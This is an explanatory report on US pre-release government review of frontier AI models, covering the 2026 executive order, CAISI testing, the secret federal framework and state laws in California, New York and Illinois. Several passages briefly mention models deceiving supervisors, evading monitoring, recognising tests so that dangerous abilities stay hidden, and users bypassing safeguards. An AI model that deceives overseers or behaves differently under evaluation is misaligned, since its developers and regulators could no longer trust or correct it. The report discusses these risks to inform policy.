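# Government review of frontier AI models before release: scope, burden and exemptions for smaller developers

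## What is pre-deployment government review?

Pre-deployment government review is the examination of an AI model by government officials, or testers working for them, before its developer releases it to outsiders. The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. They can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Any law on the subject has to define which models it applies to, known as its covered models, and each law defines them differently. As of early December 2026, the United States has a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed several competing bills that would make review compulsory.

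### From training to release

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and this gives the model broad knowledge. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which lawmakers write as a power of ten, such as 10^26. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards. They alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied, then add an interface, filters and tools to make a usable product.

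At that point the company can start using the model. It often uses it for real tasks only within the company at first, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls internal deployment. The model is released when people outside the company get access. Usually it stays on computers the company controls, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the company can still change or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the company instead publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"). Anyone can then download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies.

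Release is a good point for a check because it has a specific date and the number of people who could misuse the model rises sharply. For an open-weight model, it is also the last chance to hold the model back. Regulators can easily see a release because customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all start looking at the model at once. Kwon and Casper trace the practice of attaching legal duties at release to the regulation of ordinary products, where a firm develops a product before selling it and the harm comes from customers using it.

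AI fits that pattern imperfectly. Companies use their most capable models internally, sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and sometimes with permission to read proprietary code or start new training runs. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. If a model does such work for six months before its release, a check on release day is too late to prevent any harm it might have done in that time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, also raises the possibility that companies will release less and keep their best systems to themselves for competitive gain. Most of the definitions of "deploy" it examines are loose enough to cover internal use, but "pre-deployment review" ordinarily means review before release.

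### What reviewers look for

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, listed dangers that still match American concerns fairly well. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", reproduced in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers models that could substantially help non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that could automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or that could evade human control through deception.

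For weapons risks, testers try to measure how much further a novice gets with the model than without it. The results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not show that the models would give such help.

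Cyberattacks are easier to test for, since a tester can give the model real software and see whether it finds a flaw and produces a working attack. The difficulty is that defenders want the same skill so they can find and patch flaws first. For loss of human control, testers look for signs that a model deceives its supervisors or works around their monitoring. But Bengio and colleagues note that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release.

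The 2023 definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them. A reviewer concerned about this needs to know what the model can do without them, and so may ask for more than the version the public will see.

Jurisdictions differ somewhat on which risks they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all the US state bills cover weapons and cyberattacks and most add loss of control, while the European Union also includes societal harms such as large-scale manipulation. The current American bills define harm as "catastrophic" only above roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

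### Four forms of review

Government review schemes vary widely in how much power they give the government over a model's release. Suppose a company called Larkfield has 300 employees, builds one frontier model a year and has just finished this year's. It depends on that model for most of its income, and the model is capable enough that every scheme below would cover it.

The weakest form is notification, a duty to tell the government about a model with no duty to wait for an answer. Executive Order 14110 worked this way. Its operative section, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one. Until the Secretary settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained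 mainly on biological sequence data. Larkfield would have had to describe:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of its red-teaming (structured attempts to make the model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability), along with whatever it had done about them.

Because an intent to build was enough to trigger the reporting duty, Larkfield would have filed its first report before training finished, and perhaps before it began. It would have kept reporting after that, but the reporting section contained no waiting period and no power to halt a release, so the decision to release would have stayed with Larkfield. Officials would have read Larkfield's account of the model but would not necessarily have had access to the model itself.

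An access period gives officials a set number of days to test the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, encourages developers to grant 30 days of access before release, cut from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Certain operators of critical infrastructure are also to get access, presumably so that they can patch their systems before attackers have the same tool. Larkfield would now give officials working access to its model, and probably the time of a few engineers to answer questions. If it followed the order, it would wait a month before release. It could then decide whether to release the model regardless of what the testers had found, because the order stops short of licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling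 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Any access period has the problem that the model keeps changing during it. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 20 of a 30-day period and Larkfield retrains the model to fix it. The public will then get a version that officials tested for at most ten days, or not at all if the fix takes longer. A rule can restart the period after each substantial change, but it would then have to define "substantial", and Larkfield would have a reason to delay fixes until after release.

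A stop order is a power to forbid or halt a release that would otherwise be lawful. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting one in September 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, contains a more detailed version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Larkfield would have to host the evaluators, give them access to unannounced models, and wait for the tests to finish. It could then release the model without government approval unless the Secretary blocked it, in which case it would have to wait until it had satisfied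 the Secretary, without knowing in advance how long that would take.

The strongest form is approval, in which a company may not release a model until an authority permits it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime of this kind, with independent verification organizations doing the testing. Larkfield would have to gather evidence that its model is safe enough, submit it, and wait as long as the authority takes to decide. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary process may bind companies more tightly in practice than its written terms do.

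Officials can refuse a release under either a stop-order or an approval scheme, but the two differ when officials do nothing. Larkfield can then go ahead under a stop-order scheme but not under approval, so an understaffed agency lets dangerous models through in the first case and holds up harmless ones in the second. A legislature can make the two more alike by adding a deadline. If approval is automatic after 60 days without an answer, the scheme works much like a stop order with a 60-day access period attached. Bills also combine the forms. The SAFE AI Act pairs its blocking power with safety standards that models must meet, which brings it closer to approval than the power alone would.

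### Duties after release, and private audits

Bills that require review often include other rules for AI companies that serve different purposes. Incident reporting, for example, applies after something has gone wrong. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and California's S.B. 53 ordinarily gives them 15 days. Neither deadline delays a release, though reviewers may learn from the reports what to test for in the next model.

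Liability comes later still, when someone who has been harmed seeks compensation. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The prospect of paying compensation may make a company more careful before release, even if no official reviews the model. Lorica (2026), who is openly skeptical of new regulation, points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that liability is difficult to assign in practice, because when an application causes harm, it is hard to separate a fault in the underlying model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

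A third-party audit is a check of a developer's safety measures by an independent private body, either before or after release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These audits are not government review, even though the government brokered the accord, because no public authority examines the model or has it examined on its behalf. Private testers can still take part in government review. Under the MONITOR Act, they would run the tests, but a public authority would decide how to act on the results.

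### How the question arose

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. The Biden administration chose notification instead, through Executive Order 14110, which also prompted the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) recounts. The institute signed its first voluntary testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration generally opposed new regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS,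 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process in which models would be released only after being proven safe, which sounds like approval. The June order instead created a voluntary access period. Meanwhile, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On June 12, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

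### What the dispute turns on

Larkfield's managers, reading the rival bills, would first want to know whether their model is covered. Thresholds based on training compute, company revenue and what the model can do in tests could give different answers. If the model is covered, they would ask how much work review involves. Submitting a file of test results, delaying release by a month and hosting a team of resident evaluators are different burdens for a company with 300 people and one product.

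They would also ask whether a company of their size might be exempt. The case for an exemption is strongest if small companies build weaker models, but that assumption is less certain than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot push past the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy. But a small company could release a model that is behind today's frontier and would still have alarmed officials a year earlier. Whether such a model should worry them now depends on how much defenses have improved since then.

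## What does the US government check before release today?

Federal officials test some frontier models before release, mainly for dangers to national security, and developers take part by agreement. The testing happens under two overlapping arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five companies, the oldest from 2024. Executive Order 14409 added a second process in June 2026 and gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, the main role in deciding which models it covers. No public document sets a standard that models must meet under either arrangement. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to cut off users' access to two Anthropic models, and any company deciding whether to cooperate must now consider that.

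### Testing by CAISI

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the official account. The agreements let government testers examine a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer.

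Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A thorough assessment also needs the ordinary version, because the danger depends partly on how easily users can get past the safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This presumably matters most for weapons, where a tester may need secret knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would work. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

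By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, if all of them took place under the agreements. The total is a crude measure because NIST does not break it down by company or separate tests before release from tests after it, and one evaluation might be a check of a single skill or several weeks of work. NIST also does not report how often CAISI's findings led a company to change a model or delay a launch. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI points out a weakness and the developer decides what to do about it. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no power to hold a model back.

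### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) lead the process, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The section does not mention CAISI, even though it is the industry's primary government contact for testing.

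The agencies first have to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also need a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Under the Biden administration's 2023 order, a developer could tell whether it had to report by checking its training compute against a threshold of 10^26 operations. Now it has to ask, because the benchmark is secret. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a published test would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

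The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would not be a covered frontier model under the order's text. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, so a government test for biological weapons risks would probably have to happen under them.

A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while still building it. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". That access comes with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The partners are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. Section 2 of the order gives rural hospitals,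 community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might receive covered models.

Under the order, officials get access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. Journalists usually describe this as 30 days before public release. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that gave officials a week would still comply. The public may also get the model well after the partners do, since the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company, gives officials its model on September 1 and they take all 30 days. The partners get the model on October 1. If they need three weeks to find and patch flaws in their own systems, Larkfield releases the model to the public on October 22, more than seven weeks after officials first saw it.

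The draft the White House withdrew in May had a 90-day period instead. For a company like Larkfield, that would have been a quarter of the time before its next model was due.

Section 3(c) makes the process voluntary by providing that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give officials, so they could still block a release if one of those laws allowed it. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so Larkfield could not sue under the order if officials kept it waiting for 60 days or let a copy of its model leak.

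### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and more than seven weeks before the review framework was due. On June 12 the government issued a directive that placed both models under export controls and barred non-US citizens from using them. It lifted the controls on June 30.

Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad, but under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can also count as an export. An online service generally doesn't know its customers' citizenship, so the simplest way to obey such a directive is to turn the model off for everyone. Forlini (2026) writes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the directive effectively took the two models off the market, and that the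 government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again.

The dispute concerned a way around the models' safeguards. Executive Order 14409 did little to settle it because the benchmark measures what a model can do, and section 3 sets no standard for how well safeguards have to hold. A standard is needed because users sometimes get past the safeguards of any model, and the results range from making it swear to giving a novice a working cyberattack. A reviewer has to decide how easy, reliable and harmful a bypass must be before the model has to be withdrawn.

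The wording of section 3(c) did not bar the directive, because the government relied on export controls and not on the order. The directive was also not pre-deployment review, since customers had already been using the models for three days. For those customers, a withdrawal may well have been worse than a delayed launch, because a company cannot build anything on a model it has not yet received.

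The next launches went more smoothly. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both companies would probably have shared their models even without the June directive, because OpenAI had had a testing agreement for almost two years by then and Google DeepMind had signed one in May. The directive may have had more effect on how long they were willing to wait for an answer.

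### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading laboratories had not seen the details beforehand and that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, much of it may simply put existing practice in writing.

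The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but does not require secrecy for the rest of the process, so keeping the rest secret was the administration's choice.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It is not obvious how this fits with the order's test, which uses a score on a cyber benchmark. For example, the reported definition seems to cover a model that is the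 best in the world at biology but unremarkable at hacking, while the order's definition does not.

During the 30 days, developers and officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. The framework would also limit employees' access, but it is unclear whether this means government employees or the developer's own. If it means the developer's own, the review would be much more demanding, because Larkfield might have to stop using its best model internally for a month. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

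The government also encouraged companies to submit near-final models. These change less during review, but developers have less time to fix whatever officials find.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Axios also reports it. The exclusion seems to apply to open models in general, not only American ones. Axios adds that the framework explicitly says nothing in it restricts open models after release. Many companies with less advanced systems also appear likely to fall outside the framework.

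Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which groups on both left and right signed, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but they want to see the standards, requirements and process. They argue that the framework gives officials first access to very powerful technology and power over who else gets it, and that Congress cannot legislate well without knowing what the executive branch already does. They also object that secrecy favors the largest laboratories. Accounts differ on how well smaller developers were represented at the August meeting. Forlini's sources say a variety of smaller companies attended, while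 Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

A lawsuit has not produced the document either. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It had asked for information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce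 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December 2026, there was still no public version of the framework.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which the companies are to hire outside auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will also set up "robust internal controls" and a board committee to read its internal and external auditors' findings. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), and to prevent models from hacking into other systems, according to Duball in *White House, major AI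 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Like the audits, the other steps give officials no access to a model and set no conditions for releasing one. An auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the company's own board. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but under the published steps each company checks itself. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. He called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

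*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves important questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Supporters of self-regulation can point to OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. This shows that a company will sometimes stop a release without being ordered to, but it is weaker evidence for the accord, which had not yet been signed.

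The companies in the different arrangements overlap only partly:

| Company | CAISI testing agreement | Reported at the August 4 meeting | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | None announced by May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
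| Nvidia | None announced by May 2026 | Yes | Yes |

### How voluntary is the process?

Even before the framework was finished, observers doubted that it was voluntary. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the open questions in late July. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) goes further and describes the framework as rules by which the government "now governs" AI models. That is one side's description in a lawsuit, and if taken literally, it contradicts section 3(c) of the order. There is no known penalty for developers that decline to take part. The framework apparently would not cover developers of open models or of models well behind the frontier.

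A company with a leading closed model is in a different position, because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. If that company were Larkfield, with one product and 300 salaries to pay, it would probably choose the review, even though skipping it looks better when only days are counted. The review would certainly take time, up to 30 days, while a repeat of the June directive would mean losing 18 days and might never happen. But some of the 30 days may add no delay, since Larkfield would spend part of that time on its own final tests anyway. A directive would come without warning, just after launch, when new customers were deciding whether to rely on the product, and Larkfield could not know in advance whether it would last 18 days or 90.

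Companies also have reasons other than fear to take part. Government testers can use classified knowledge that companies lack, and their findings may help a company fix a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it. A developer that takes part also has a say in which partners get its model early. So the fact that most leading laboratories take part does not by itself show that the government is forcing them.

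Based on public information, review is legally voluntary for all developers and probably voluntary in practice for most. For the few frontier companies with closed models, it works more like an access period backed by an occasional stop order, and the government has not said what would lead it to issue one. The best evidence that review is voluntary in practice would be a company that refused it, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences. Outsiders would have trouble recognizing such a case because the government has published neither the threshold nor a list of covered models.

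This also leaves the government with less control than a formal stop order would. Export controls are a clumsy substitute. The June directive restricted access by foreigners, and it kept the models from Americans only because the two groups are hard to separate. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could in principle have kept serving Americans a model that officials considered unsafe. The process also depends heavily on who is president. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office, and a later president could end the present arrangement just as quickly.

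## What do laws already in force require before release?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding laws on frontier models. California's has applied since January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois phases in its main duties over 2027 and 2028. The four laws mostly require a developer to write down how it handles severe risks, follow that plan and publish an account of each model by its release date. None of them requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model.

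### Who the state laws cover

The three states use nearly identical definitions. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

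Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. Size is measured by revenue, which doesn't include money from investors, so a startup that has raised billions but sold little has fewer duties unless a company with large revenues controls it.

The state laws may cover very few models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. No model from Anthropic or Google was on the list. These are outside estimates, so a developer may be covered without anyone else being able to tell. But if the estimates are roughly right, the laws did not cover some of the models that worried officials most in 2026.

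California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company could tell, before it starts training a model, that the law will apply to it. The law's findings also state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

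### What California requires by release day

A large frontier developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight.

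The second document is a transparency report on each new model, or on a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to publish one, and for a smaller company it is short:

- the company's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date, its languages and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the "system card" or "model card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

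Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $200 million in revenue last year. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it can meet the law's pre-release requirements with a single web page. It doesn't have to write a framework or assess catastrophic risks, though it must not make misleading claims about those risks. If its revenue rises to $600 million, all the duties apply from the following year, even if its next model is no more dangerous than the last.

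The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish it when it releases the model. The company posts the report on its website instead of sending it to a regulator, so officials learn about the model when everyone else does. This makes the report a slightly weaker check before release than the notification that President Biden's 2023 order required.

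California officials may also learn about some models before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company that uses a model internally for six months before releasing it might therefore have to report on it once or twice in that time. The office keeps these summaries confidential. They count as notification, but their due dates don't depend on when a developer plans to release a model.

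### How much the framework constrains a developer

SB 53 lets each developer choose the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework and sets no required level of safety. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with that framework. Complying is therefore easier for a company that promises little. Companies still have some reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and competitors can read the framework.

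The developer also has some control over timing. After materially changing its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company whose nearly finished model failed one of its own thresholds could apparently loosen the threshold on June 1, release the model on June 2 and explain the change at the end of the month. It would still have to publish its risk assessment summaries by release day, and they could not be misleading, so a careful reader might notice the change, but nobody would have had the chance to object before the release. The framework also sets out how the developer decides whether a modified model is different enough to need a new report.

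Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53. They argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to know which rules will work, but that waiting could expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies a role in verifying what the companies report.

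This seems a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but the statute provides little means of verifying what companies disclose about a release. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model and requires it to review only incident reports, not transparency reports. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. An official who doubts a company's account of its model currently has to rely on whistleblowers, whom the law protects, or on outside researchers who test the model once it is public.

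### The filing requirement in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's rules on the framework and transparency report. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

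New York also has a rule that resembles licensing. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and has paid its share of the office's costs. Illinois has almost the same rule, which its emergency management agency will administer starting on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal proposal that would suspend them for three years, notes that the proposal omits these filings.

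The statement identifies the company, not the model. It gives the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes or it transfers ownership of the model. A company with a valid filing could release five models without updating it, as long as none of those facts changed. Neither statute lists any grounds for rejecting a complete filing, so the rule is closer to registering a business than to approving a product.

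Both agencies decide what information the form asks for, so the requirement could grow. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. If it asked for test results on each model before release, New York would have a real notification scheme without new legislation. A developer might argue in court, however, that the office had exceeded its authority.

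For now, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes. A year of penalties would total $365,000, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily pay. The penalty clause in both laws also refers to a "large frontier model", which neither law defines. A court would probably read this drafting slip as meaning a frontier model from a large frontier developer, but a reluctant company could dispute that reading.

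### The outside audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It was the third such state law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The other two states, California and New York, had considered requiring them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. CSIS reports that New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. In both states, a large developer now only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

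The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

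The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the Act does not otherwise define (DLA Piper, 2026). Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

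This audit covers the company's procedures. The list of required contents does not oblige the auditor to test a model, and a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. The audit is also annual and not tied to releases. If an auditor finished in January 2028 and the company released a new model in March, the next audit might not cover that model until it had been in public use for ten months. Still, the first audits will produce an outsider's account of whether a laboratory did what it said it would do, which no state has now.

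The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a possible middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review. Illinois adopts this approach only in part, because it doesn't license auditors. Its law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few firms are likely to have that experience unless they have worked for the laboratories in another capacity.

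Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state rule if the state agency designates that federal rule. The federal rule must require comparable audits and incident reports. The voluntary federal process of June 2026 would probably not qualify, since the underlying order requires neither.

### What a violation costs

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law in each state but faces none of these penalties.

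A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue cutoff, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Several failures in one release could count as separate violations, so the total might be higher. Even so, a fine of this size would rarely exceed the profit from launching a leading model a month earlier. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim might worry a company more, because its business customers and insurers would see it.

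None of the three statutes expressly authorizes anyone to stop a release on safety grounds. If New York's attorney general learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model in violation of its own framework, the RAISE Act would let the attorney general seek a fine but would not provide a way to keep the model off the market during the case.

### The European Union's rules

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together form a coherent regime and move American regulation toward something like the EU's AI Act. The paperwork is similar, but the European law covers more models and its regulator has stronger powers.

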